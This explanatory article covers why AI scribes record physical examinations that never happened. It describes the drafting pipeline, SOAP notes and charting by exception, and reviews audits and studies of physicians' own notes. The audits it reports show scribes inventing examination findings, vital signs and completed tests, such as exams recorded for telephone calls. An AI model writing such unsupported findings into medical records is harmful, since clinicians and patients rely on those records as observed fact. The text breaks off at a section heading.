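# Why AI-written medical notes record examinations that were not done, and how to train models to leave blanks

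## From a recorded visit to a written note

An AI scribe is software that records a clinical visit and drafts the medical note from it. It is also called an ambient scribe because it runs in the background while the clinician and patient talk, without anyone dictating to it. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) reports that about 30% of physician practices use AI scribes, and cites one large health system where more than 7,000 physicians used them in over 2.5 million visits within 14 months. Doctors like these tools mainly because they spend less time typing, both during the visit and in the evening.

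Topaz and colleagues list several failures, including drafts that document an examination nobody carried out. For example, a patient comes in with a sore throat and the doctor examines only the throat, but the draft adds that the heart sounded normal and the lungs were clear. Such an entry is an *unperformed finding*, a result in the note from an examination that did not take place. It is one kind of *invention*, which is any statement in the note that the source does not support, even if it happens to be true. The *source* is everything the model received about the visit, usually the audio or its transcript. Audits have found different rates of invention, but the way a scribe works explains why the examination section is especially prone to it.

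### The workflow

*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden* describes a pilot of DAX Copilot, an AI scribe. Clinicians asked everyone in the room for permission to record, started the recording in a phone app, and stopped it when the visit ended. The software then returned a draft note, usually in less than a minute, that included a physical examination section.

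*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) divides the process into stages. The microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, which the phone measures thousands of times a second and stores as numbers. Speech-recognition software converts the numbers into text. Where voices overlap or a word is unclear, several transcripts are possible, and the software chooses a probable one. It may also label the speakers. A language model then receives the transcript, with instructions about the note's format, and writes the draft. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft, and the signed version enters the patient's record.

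The format instructions often include a template, a list of headings or fields for the model to fill. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says users can sometimes customise these templates. The model need not be a medical one, and can be a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Singapore General Hospital built its scribe, Note Buddy, from speech recognition and GPT-4o, without fine-tuning GPT-4o, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Some products also give the model parts of the patient's existing record.

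Kuhn stresses that each stage works only from the output of the stage before it, never from the visit itself. This matters less for the patient's story, which the patient tells aloud, than for the physical examination, much of which clinicians do silently with their eyes, hands and a stethoscope. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family physicians in the Toronto area, after shadowing five in clinic and having the other twelve walk through their use of the software. Fourteen described scribes leaving out information that nobody had said aloud. When a patient says "it hurts here", one of these doctors names the spot, the left inner knee, so that the microphone picks it up.

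Many clinicians have changed how they examine patients for the same reason. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. One narrates a rectal examination while performing it, and another makes a point of saying stock phrases such as "regular rhythm" and "lungs are clear" aloud. In KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, the Pennsylvania physician Dina Capalongo says that when she puts her stethoscope to the artery in a patient's neck, she tells the patient she hears no bruit, the sound of turbulent blood flow.

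But clinicians can't narrate everything, and some don't want to. One of the Toronto physicians told a patient that a lump needed further investigation, and only later wrote down that the mass was large and fixed to the chest. "I would never say that to her," the physician explained. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a professor of colon and rectal surgery in Minnesota, told KFF Health News that she holds some remarks back during uncomfortable examinations and records them after the visit. A good note also lists relevant things that the clinician looked for and did not find, and reciting them to a patient feels odd. Physicians in *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* asked for a tool that wouldn't require them to speak the examination aloud. A transcript that doesn't mention a part of the body is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone examined it.

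The clinician is supposed to catch errors by reviewing the note before signing it, and is responsible for its content once it is signed. Catching errors this way depends on remembering the visit. In the study by Huang and colleagues, a physician who came across an unfamiliar statement in a draft could not decide whether the patient had said it or the scribe had made it up, and put the odds at "50/50".

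### What the language model does

*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as a neural network that developers train on large quantities of text to predict the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. To draft a note, the software predicts a likely next token, appends it, and repeats until it reaches a stopping point. The transcript, the template and the patterns in the training text all heavily influence these predictions, but nothing in the procedure itself checks a predicted finding against the visit. For example, "clear" is a likely next word after the heading "Lungs" in any ordinary note.

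Prediction alone makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with no training beyond prediction. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush and then ran on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers therefore train models further, and the methods matter for blanks as well as for manners:

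- *Supervised fine-tuning* uses example inputs with the desired outputs, such as transcripts with finished notes, and adjusts the model until those outputs become more probable.
- *Preference training* starts from people choosing the better of two outputs. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and its scores then steer the language model.
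- *Reinforcement learning* is the general method of letting a model produce outputs, scoring them, and making high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from a reward model or from an automatic check, for instance whether a mathematical answer is correct.

Any of these can teach a model either to leave a field blank or to fill it regardless, depending on what the examples contain and which outputs score higher.

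Scoring thousands of notes by hand is slow, so researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a second language model that checks or grades a document. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) describes two modes: grading one output against criteria and picking the better of two. The judge's verdicts can agree with those of human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, but small changes in the judge's instructions can bias them.

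### The SOAP note

Many templates follow the SOAP note format, which the physician Larry Weed devised about half a century ago. The letters stand for Subjective, Objective, Assessment and Plan. According to the online medical reference StatPearls, Subjective holds what the patient reports, including the complaint, its history and past illnesses. Objective holds vital signs such as temperature, physical examination findings, laboratory results and imaging. Assessment gives the diagnosis or possible diagnoses, and Plan sets out tests, treatment and follow-up.

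Symptoms go in the first part of the note, Subjective, and signs go in the second, Objective. "Stomach pain" is a symptom because the patient reported it. "Abdominal tenderness to palpation" is a sign because somebody pressed on the abdomen and observed the response. An entry under Objective therefore implies that somebody did something to observe the finding. For example, "lungs clear" implies that a person listened to the chest with a stethoscope and heard nothing abnormal.

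The rest of the note builds on such entries. *Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* describes how Weed's structure works: raw data go into the Subjective and Objective sections, the Assessment is a conclusion drawn from them, and the Plan is based on that conclusion. A teaching template from the University of New Mexico requires subjective and objective findings to support every problem on the list. Another doctor reading the note months later takes the examination section as observed fact and reasons from it, and a court may do the same. Medical records are legal documents that courts routinely admit as evidence, as I Advance Senior Care's *Charting with a jury in mind* notes.

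The Objective section does not have to be complete. According to the University of Washington's *Outpatient SOAP Notes*, clinicians do a focused examination that fits the patient's problem at most outpatient visits. Complete examinations usually take place when a patient joins the practice, and occasionally at wellness visits. So it is normal for a visit not to include a heart or lung examination, and a template with a field for every organ system will usually have more fields than the clinician has findings to record.

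### A sore-throat visit

For example, a patient comes in with a sore throat. The clinician looks into the mouth and says the tonsils are red, takes the temperature and reads out 38.1, then silently feels the neck for swollen glands. Nobody examines the heart or lungs. The scribe's template has five fields, and the table shows three notes a model might draft.

| Field | In the room | In the transcript | Faithful note | Fully filled note | Empty note |
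| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throat | Examined, finding spoken | Tonsils are red | Tonsils red | Tonsils red | |
| Temperature | Measured, value spoken | 38.1 | 38.1 °C | 38.1 °C | |
| Neck | Examined in silence | Nothing | Not documented in the recording | Supple, no swollen glands | |
| Heart | Not examined | Nothing | Not documented in the recording | Regular rhythm, no murmur | |
| Lungs | Not examined | Nothing | Not documented in the recording | Clear on both sides | |

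Three of the five entries in the fully filled note are invented, though it looks like the best of the three notes because it is complete, fluent and plausible for someone with a sore throat and a mild fever. The heart and lung entries describe examinations that the clinician did not do. The clinician did feel the neck, and the glands may well have been normal, but the neck entry is still invented because nothing in the source supports it. If the glands were swollen, the note records the opposite of what the clinician found.

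The empty note contains no inventions, but it is useless. A *blank* is an empty field or an explicit "not documented", and it is the right entry when the source gives no value. The source did give values for throat and temperature, so those two are *needless blanks*. They are also *omissions*, relevant facts that the source establishes and the document leaves out. Counting only inventions would rank the empty note equal to the faithful one, and counting only completed fields would rank the fully filled note highest.

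A finding can be examined and spoken, like the throat and the temperature; examined in silence, like the neck; or not examined, like the heart and lungs. These three states describe what happened in the room. A fourth state, unknown to the model, describes what the model can tell from the transcript. The neck, heart and lungs are all unknown to the model because the transcript doesn't mention any of them.

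The audio probably wouldn't show whether the clinician did the examination either. NHS England suggests that buyers ask whether a product cuts long silences from the recording, and even an intact pause doesn't show what the clinician was doing. Noise or overlapping voices can also drown out a finding that the clinician said aloud.

This is why the faithful note has "not documented in the recording" in three fields rather than "not performed". "Not performed" is a claim about what happened in the exam room. It would be false for the neck and true only by luck for the heart and lungs, so the model would be inventing it in all three fields. The model could write it if the clinician had said, for example, that the chest could wait until next time. The clinician knows what happened, and can add the neck finding during review and mark the heart and lungs as not examined.

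Epidemiologists met the same difficulty in health records long before AI scribes. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* calls it "hidden missingness". Structured records rarely show that somebody looked for a disease and did not find it, so a patient with no diagnosis code may be free of the disease or may never have been tested for it. The paper distinguishes a "strong no", which rests on good information, from a "weak no", which does not. In a note, "lungs clear" looks the same whether it records a careful listen, which makes it a strong no, or was invented with no information behind it.

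### Charting by exception

Leaving the three fields empty is a problem in some records because an empty field already has a meaning there. The College of Nurses of Ontario's *Who decides the use of charting by exception?* defines *charting by exception*, a method common in nursing, as documenting only findings or care outside the expected norms. Osmosis' *Standards & methods of documentation* gives the underlying assumption that every finding is normal and every care task complete unless somebody has documented otherwise. In an example from the tutorial *Documentation Basics*, a nurse who hears clear lungs need not write that down. Some hospitals want an entry such as "within defined limits" at the first assessment, and others accept a blank.

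Virtually every facility that charts by exception does it differently, according to NSO's *Charting by exception*. NSO, which offers liability insurance to nurses, also warns that a lawyer for an injured patient may argue from the opposite convention, "not charted, not done". Teachers drill a version of that rule into both nurses and physicians. One reader of the sore-throat note can therefore take an empty lungs field to mean that the lungs were normal, while another concludes that nobody listened. Somebody may also have listened and forgotten to write it down. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* found that 26% of the primary care notes it reviewed at the US Department of Veterans Affairs lacked reports of diagnostic test results. Reviewers could not tell from the notes whether there were no results to report or somebody had overlooked them.

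Charting by exception can work when a written policy defines "normal" and a person has made the assessment. With an AI scribe, the second condition is no longer guaranteed, because a field in its draft can be empty when nobody did the assessment. An explicit entry for missing information removes the ambiguity, and health-data standards have codes for this. Researchers who rely on records already follow a similar rule. *Variation in prehospital ACS care within a single city*, a study of emergency care for suspected heart attacks, classified treatments without an entry as "not documented". Where the crew had recorded no pain assessment, the study left the case out of its count of patients who might have needed morphine, because entering "no pain" would have treated a missing record as a finding about the patient.

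## What audits of AI scribes have found

Published audits give many error rates for AI scribes, but none of the main ones gives a rate for findings recorded from examinations that were not done. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) come closest in *One note in three*. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error survived their checks, and two of the three products recorded physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

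The authors did the work at Composo and build commercial evaluation tools, so they have a financial interest in how people evaluate AI products. They did not use their own commercial products to count the errors. They published every prompt and every error they counted, so outsiders can rerun the method. However, outsiders can't check the figures for a particular product, because the authors withheld the scribes' names and the text of the notes.

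### How the census counted errors

Fox and colleagues tested three AI scribe products on 142 consultations, in a study they call a census. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of UK primary care in which real clinicians saw actors, and 45 were simulated outpatient visits from the US. The authors wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A was given a transcript and wrote two notes per consultation, using two templates, so it produced half of all the notes. Scribes B and C were given replayed audio. None of the three had the patient's record.

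Language models did nearly all the checking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 read each note against its transcript twelve times. In each of eleven passes it looked for one known kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a patient's account written up as an examination, and in the twelfth it looked for any other errors. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them as high or medium importance.

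Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each of those 5,898 candidates. They were told to reject a candidate if doing so was at all defensible, and when in doubt. A candidate counted as a verified finding if both models upheld it. When they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided. In the end, 618 candidates were verified, about one in ten.

The 618 findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of those audited (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Several passes could catch the same mistake, so a model grouped the findings that a single correction would fix, leaving about 265 distinct errors.

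Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidate errors the models had verified. A physician among the authors agreed with 20 of 21 verified findings, and a clinician with no part in the study agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But the samples also contained 13 candidates that the models had rated important and then rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors too. The models may have rejected many real errors as arguable or minor. Clinicians may also tend to agree with any finding they are shown, which the study can't rule out.

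The 31.3% depends on the mix of consultations, so it is not an estimate for ordinary clinics. The share of notes with a verified error ranged from 13.5% for ten scripts that an author wrote without knowing about the planted details to 43.4% for the UK recordings. It also differed among the three products, at 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. Fox and colleagues decline to rank them, partly because Scribe A was given a clean transcript while the others worked from audio.

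Many of the errors resemble records of examinations that were not done, because the product supplied a value that the source did not give. In one consultation the patient's name is inaudible, and the note calls the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In another, a patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer to the question about allergies, and the note lists an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that entry might withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

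Of the 618 findings, 93 are invented names or sexes and 44 are vague times turned into exact dates. A scribe with access to the patient's record would probably avoid most of the invented identities, and it would have the date of the visit. Without these two groups, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The census does not include how often a product marked a detail as unknown, so the number of inventions cannot be compared with the number of correct blanks.

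### Physical examinations over the telephone

A clinician on the telephone can't press on an abdomen or look at a rash, so an auditor doesn't have to consider whether an examination was done in silence. If the note records that the clinician did a physical examination on the call, the entry is wrong.

Fox and colleagues verified 42 findings of this kind, corresponding to about 13 distinct errors, from ten telephone consultations. Scribe C produced 31 of the findings, Scribe B produced 11, and Scribe A produced none. In one call, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot. Scribe C's note still has a physical examination section that describes the rash.

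Such an entry can come from what the patient said, and the patient may well have described a rash over the telephone. The error is recording that symptom as a sign observed by the clinician. The study graded all 42 findings "critical", which its written rubric defines as errors that could plausibly change treatment or safety.

The census reports a count rather than a rate because its data do not reliably label which consultations were remote. The ten calls are those in which this error appeared and the transcript established that nobody had examined the patient. An unknown number of other calls without an examination may have produced accurate notes. If the data contained 12 calls without an examination in total, the products would have failed on most of them, and if there were 60, on one in six. The census therefore shows that two products on sale in 2026 make this error in more than one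 odd case, but a clinic can't use it to predict how often.

The count is also low because of how the models checked candidate errors. One of the twelve passes looked for patients' accounts written up as examinations. It produced 225 candidates, of which the checking models upheld 18 (8.0%), so at least 24 of the 42 findings came from other passes. The same models upheld 32.2% of the candidates about doses and measured values. A dose can be compared directly with the transcript, but an examination finding is easier to defend because the clinician may have looked without saying so.

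Some of the 207 rejected candidates were probably real errors. The independent clinician reviewed four candidates, from all categories, that the models had rejected. Two of them concerned examinations, and the clinician judged both to be real errors. In one, the scribe had turned a general warning about meningitis into an observed rash that does not fade under pressure, although the patient's rash did fade. In the other, the note contained skin findings from a consultation that may not have included an examination.

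A smaller group of 13 findings, 12 of them from Scribe C, concerns vital signs in four consultations. In one case, a patient reported a home temperature reading of 37°C, and the note listed it among the vital signs as an observed measurement of 13.7°C. A reader would notice that 13.7°C is impossible. A home reading copied correctly into the vital signs would be much harder to notice, because it would look like any other measurement.

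All three products also recorded tests as done when the clinician had only planned them. There were 32 such findings, from 11 consultations. In one consultation, reception still had to find a slot for an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), but Scribe C's note said the ECG was performed in clinic that day.

None of these findings gives a figure for in-person visits, where a clinician can examine a patient without saying so. In the sore-throat visit, "lungs clear" would have no more support in the transcript than the rash did. But the transcript wouldn't show that nobody had listened to the chest, so a checker told to accept any defensible entry might well let it stand.

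### What other audits counted

In most other audits, reviewers who were not at the visit compared the note with a recording or script. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) used scripts based on recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the doctor read each script aloud to one of two commercial scribes. The residents then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors in 31 of them (70%).

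Two reviewers sorted these errors into omissions, additions, wrong output and misplaced or irrelevant text. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, while additions came to ten across both. An invented examination would count as an addition, but so would any other unsupported statement, so the count doesn't show how many examinations were invented. The simulated visits were also read from a script, so the scribes heard everything the doctor had to report. This made the task easier than a real visit, where a doctor may examine a patient without speaking.

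In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played recordings of four standardised encounters to six scribes. They rated the notes good to excellent, though no product was consistently free of errors. The common errors were omissions and text in the wrong part of the SOAP note. They sorted errors into types, including numbers, medication names and punctuation, but had no separate type for invented examinations.

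#### Counting sentences

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted errors by sentence in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 450 notes in 18 experiments, each using 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Fifty doctors helped check the notes, with two reviewing each sentence and a senior clinician settling disagreements. They labelled 191 of the 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) as hallucinations, the usual term for inventions in this literature. They also judged that the notes had left out 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). The doctors thought that 44% of the hallucinations could change the patient's diagnosis or management, compared with 16.7% of the omissions.

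Much of the apparent gap between 1.47% and 31.3% arises because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of notes. Notes in the first study averaged about 29 sentences, and the 191 sentences behind its rate come to 0.42 per note. The 265 distinct errors in the census, which include omissions, come to 0.47 per note. The two studies still counted different things under different standards.

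The average also combines very different results from experiments that gave the model different instructions. In one experiment, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into separate facts and produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. Another experiment, which used detailed style rules and told the model to write "not mentioned" where the transcript had no information, produced three hallucinations.

The doctors recorded which section of the note each hallucination fell in, and examination was one of the options. Asgari and colleagues single out the Plan, Assessment and Symptoms sections for major hallucinations. Even a full breakdown by section would not separate out findings from examinations that were never done, because a hallucination in the examination section can also be a wrong result from a real examination. The authors all work at Tortus AI, a London scribe vendor, and they started from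 the prompts in the company's own product.

#### AI notes against physicians' notes

The census didn't compare the scribes with doctors, so it can't show whether doctors would have done better. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison using recordings of 97 real outpatient visits. Suki, a commercial scribe, wrote one note for each visit, and a physician in the relevant specialty wrote another. Two reviewers per specialty scored both notes without knowing which was which, and reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

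The physicians behind the surprising 20% figure had not been at the visits. They worked from the same audio and transcript as the software, with no memory of the examination, so the figure isn't the error rate of ordinary medical notes. Observation studies, which compare doctors' own notes with what they did, are better evidence of that rate. The reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about hallucinated content, which didn't distinguish trivial inventions from dangerous ones, or invented examinations from invented symptoms. The study comes from Suki's own team, and every author disclosed a relationship with the company, according to Fox and colleagues.

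Palm and colleagues also had the reviewers score the notes with a version of the PDQI-9, a questionnaire that rates qualities such as accuracy and organisation from 1 to 5. The physicians' notes scored slightly higher on average, 4.25 against 4.20, but the reviewers preferred the AI notes more often, 47% to 39%. They found the AI notes more thorough, although those notes contained more invented content.

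A larger comparison favoured human note-takers more clearly. Fox and colleagues report that Reddy and colleagues (2026, *Annals of Internal Medicine*) gave five standardised primary care cases to eleven scribe products and eighteen human note-takers. Thirty raters, who did not know who had written each note, scored the AI notes below the human notes on every part of a modified PDQI-9. The scores measure general quality and do not count invented examinations. The questionnaire also may not be very reliable. When Walker and colleagues (2017) had two people rate each of 220 emergency department notes, the correlation between the two raters' scores was only 0.07.

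#### Asking the clinicians who were there

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. In the pilot, 31 physicians rated 356 of their own AI drafts, usually on the day of the visit. Because they had seen the patients themselves, they knew whether an examination had taken place even if nobody had mentioned it aloud. They reported omissions in 18% of the notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and in 5.3% an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

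The survey did not ask about examinations separately, and it defined a hallucination as information that was both inaccurate and undiscussed. If a draft invents "lungs clear" and the doctor did listen to the lungs, without commenting, and heard nothing abnormal, the doctor has no reason to report it. The 11.5% therefore leaves out inventions that happened to be true. It may also leave out false ones that the physicians missed, because they checked their notes from memory during a working day and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form.

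*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 16-week trial at an Australian hospital service, in which 100 clinicians used a scribe for 7,499 outpatient consultations. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 47% had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those said they were frequent. Their examples included weight and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed, but the study doesn't count how many there were. These measurements may never have been taken, or somebody may have taken them without mentioning them.

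In the same trial's formal quality check, a senior clinician on the project team compared 18 AI notes with the transcripts and gave them an average of 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination. This high score is compatible with the 47%, which is a share of clinicians and a poor guide to the share of notes with inventions. A clinician who uses a scribe for months can easily see at least one invention even if most notes contain none.

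#### Ontario's procurement tests

The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed how the province had approved 20 scribe vendors. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the notes. Nine of the 20 products fabricated information. One example was "no masses found", when nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. A reader would take this as the result of a physical examination or a scan. The auditors don't count such entries separately from other fabrications, such as referrals that no doctor had made.

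Twelve of the 20 products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. The conditions favoured the vendors, who produced the notes on their own premises and could have run the recordings several times before choosing a result, although they signed a statement that the notes were unedited. Note accuracy made up only 4% of the score Ontario used to approve vendors, and a product could score zero for accuracy and still pass.

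Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that the errors arose in testing, not in appointments (Canadian HR Reporter, *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*). That is true, but testing with a known recording lets an auditor tell that an entry is false, and the fact that the errors appeared in a test is no reason to expect fewer in a noisy clinic. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tests covered scribes from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The products' age is a fair reason not to treat nine in 20 as a current rate, but the census, with notes from the summer of 2026, shows that newer products still invent findings.

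The table sets the audits side by side.

| Audit | Unit | Result | Invented examinations counted separately? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes | 31.3% had a verified error of any kind | Yes, as a count: 42 findings from ten calls |
| Biro | Errors | 10 of 127 were additions | No |
| Ha and colleagues | Products | None of six consistently error-free | No |
| Asgari and colleagues | Note sentences | 1.47% hallucinated | No, but labelled by section of the note |
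| Palm and colleagues | Reviewers' ratings of notes | Hallucinations in 31% for AI, 20% for physicians | No |
| Reddy and colleagues | Quality scores | AI below humans on every part | No |
| Taylor and colleagues | Notes | 11.5% had a hallucination | No |
| Memon and colleagues | Clinicians | 47% had seen hallucinations | No, though measurements are among the examples |
| Office of the Auditor General of Ontario | Products | 9 of 20 fabricated information | No, though "no masses found" is an example |

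### Why the rates disagree

The disagreement comes partly from the units in the table and partly from real differences between products. Biro used the same reviewers for both scribes, and the share of errors that were omissions still differed by 29 percentage points. The reviewer's standard also matters, and Fox and colleagues measured its effect.

They drew 115 of their 565 notes, which contained 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 judge every candidate a second time with only the instruction changed. The original, strict instruction told the model to reject a candidate if it was, for example, a paraphrase, a normal documentation convention, a justified clinical inference or clinically immaterial. The new, lenient instruction asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

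| Model and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with GPT-5.4 as tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the lenient instruction, Claude Opus 5 upheld every candidate it had upheld under the strict one, plus 902 more. One paragraph of instructions therefore determined whether 28% or 97% of the same notes were counted as containing an error. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 changed the share of upheld candidates by only one percentage point.

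Fox and colleagues don't claim that either figure is the true rate, since no answer key exists to settle which candidates are errors. The lenient result also comes from one run of one model, on candidates that the same model had proposed. Human reviewers also lack an agreed standard. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?*, in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine. The clinicians' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

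The standard affects both the number and the mix of errors. Omissions make up 23.1% of the findings in the census, but between 54% and 86% of the errors in four earlier sets of results, including both of Biro's products. The strict instruction explains much of this difference. The checking models upheld only 6.1% of the candidate omissions, because whether a fact belonged in the note is usually arguable. They also did not count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note, even under the wrong heading. A companion study by the same group tests how well LLM judges detect omissions. Results can be close when they are measured in the same unit. Omissions affected 15.4% of notes in the census and 18% in the study by Taylor and colleagues, though the methods are so different that the similarity could be a coincidence.

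When auditors count unperformed findings, their most important choice is whether to treat a reasonable guess as an error. Vachhani and colleagues (2026), who work at a documentation vendor, tested the effect of this choice in *Beyond literal summarization*. According to Fox and colleagues, the share of flagged content in the same SOAP notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the team relabelled clinically reasonable inferences as supported.

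The census found a similar pattern. Under the strict instruction, the checking models upheld 8.0% of the candidates from the search for invented examinations. Under the lenient one, Claude Opus 5 upheld at least 63% in every category with enough candidates to measure, including this one. "Lungs clear" is a standard phrase, and for a patient with a sore throat it is usually a good guess. An auditor who accepts standard phrases and good guesses will pass many entries that the scribe should have left blank.

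## Unperformed examinations in human notes, and how models learn them

Long before AI scribes existed, doctors recorded examinations they had not done. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran et al., 2019) compared physicians' notes with what observers saw them do in two US emergency departments. When the notes described a visible examination of a body system, the observers confirmed it only 53.2% of the time. A model trained on such notes can learn the same habit, but it can also learn it from truthful notes, because clinicians often examine patients in silence.

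### Watching physicians examine patients

Nine licensed physicians, all residents in the same training programme, took part between 2016 and 2018. Observers followed them through 180 visits and ticked off each examination manoeuvre on a checklist. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates, whom the researchers had trained and then tested on video. The researchers told the physicians that this was a time-and-motion study and did not mention the notes, to keep them from documenting more carefully.

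An entry counted only if it implied an action an observer could have seen. "Lungs clear to auscultation" counted because it implies the use of a stethoscope, while "respirations unlabored" did not count. The notes contained entries that counted for 1,429 body systems, and the observers confirmed 760 of them. The median note described eight examined systems, while the median number confirmed by observers was 5.5.

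The scoring was generous to the physicians because one manoeuvre could count towards several systems. Pressing on the bones of the neck, for example, earned credit for both a neck and a musculoskeletal examination. But the undergraduate observers could miss something a physician did at a glance, and they may have missed some return visits to the bedside, so the physicians probably did examine some of the 669 unconfirmed systems. Three of the original 12 physicians withdrew their data when they learned the study's real purpose, and the remaining nine, all residents from one programme, can't represent all doctors.

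The table shows how many entries the observers could not confirm. Most of these were about body parts that had little to do with the patient's complaint.

| Reason for visit | Ear, nose and throat entries | Heart and lung entries | Abdominal and genitourinary entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ear, nose and throat | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
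| Abdominal or genitourinary | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

When a patient had chest pain, the physicians nearly always examined the chest, but observers did not see them perform the examinations for most of the ear, nose and throat findings in those notes. The invented findings are less dangerous than the overall figure suggests, because doctors rarely made up the finding that mattered most for the visit. For the same reason, nearly all of them are normal findings in places where a normal finding is likely, which makes them hard to spot.

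Observers confirmed a similar share of examination entries in visits with a human scribe (53.6%) and without one (52.8%). However, all the visits with a scribe took place at one of the two hospitals, and the study was too small to detect a modest effect.

The notes also overstated how much physicians had asked about symptoms. More than half included a catch-all statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers read as covering 14 systems. The audio recordings of those visits supported a median of five.

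### Actors with hidden recorders

In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) had actors pose as patients and visit 36 physicians with concealed audio recorders. They compared the recordings with the physicians' 105 notes and found 636 errors. Of these, 455 were findings the physician had left out, and 181, or 1.7 per note, were recorded findings that "did not take place". Ninety percent of the notes had at least one error.

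The total of 181 errors doesn't separate examination findings from other errors, so it can't be used as a rate of unperformed examinations. Sound is also poor evidence of an examination. Berdahl and Schriger (2020) explain in *Study design and ethical considerations related to using direct observation* that they considered using audio alone for the emergency department study but rejected it because they needed to see what the physicians did.

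Later studies found the same fault at different rates. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020), actors made 217 visits to 59 primary care clinicians in New Jersey. The researchers classed a task as "fictitious" if it appeared in the note but not in the audio recording of the visit. Clinicians documented unperformed tasks 18% of the time before the researchers showed them their results, and 16% of the time afterwards. The clinicians had agreed in advance to visits from actors, so they knew that somebody might check. Many of the tasks were questions or advice, such as screening for depression. For physical examinations, Schwartz and colleagues cite earlier work with actors in which nearly a third of the recorded manoeuvres had not occurred.

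In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, reviewers compared 49 notes with transcripts of the filmed visits. Nearly half the notes contained information the reviewers could not verify. Like an AI scribe, they had no record of what the clinician did silently, so some of this information was probably true.

Older studies of single actions are more favourable to doctors. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* reviews several, including one in which the record correctly showed no blood pressure measurement in 93% of the visits without one. That figure is a share of visits where the action did not happen, while the 53.2% is a share of entries in the notes, so the two can't be compared directly. Still, the result suggests that doctors seldom make up an isolated measurement, and that the problem is in sections where many normal findings are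 recorded together.

### Normal findings by the block

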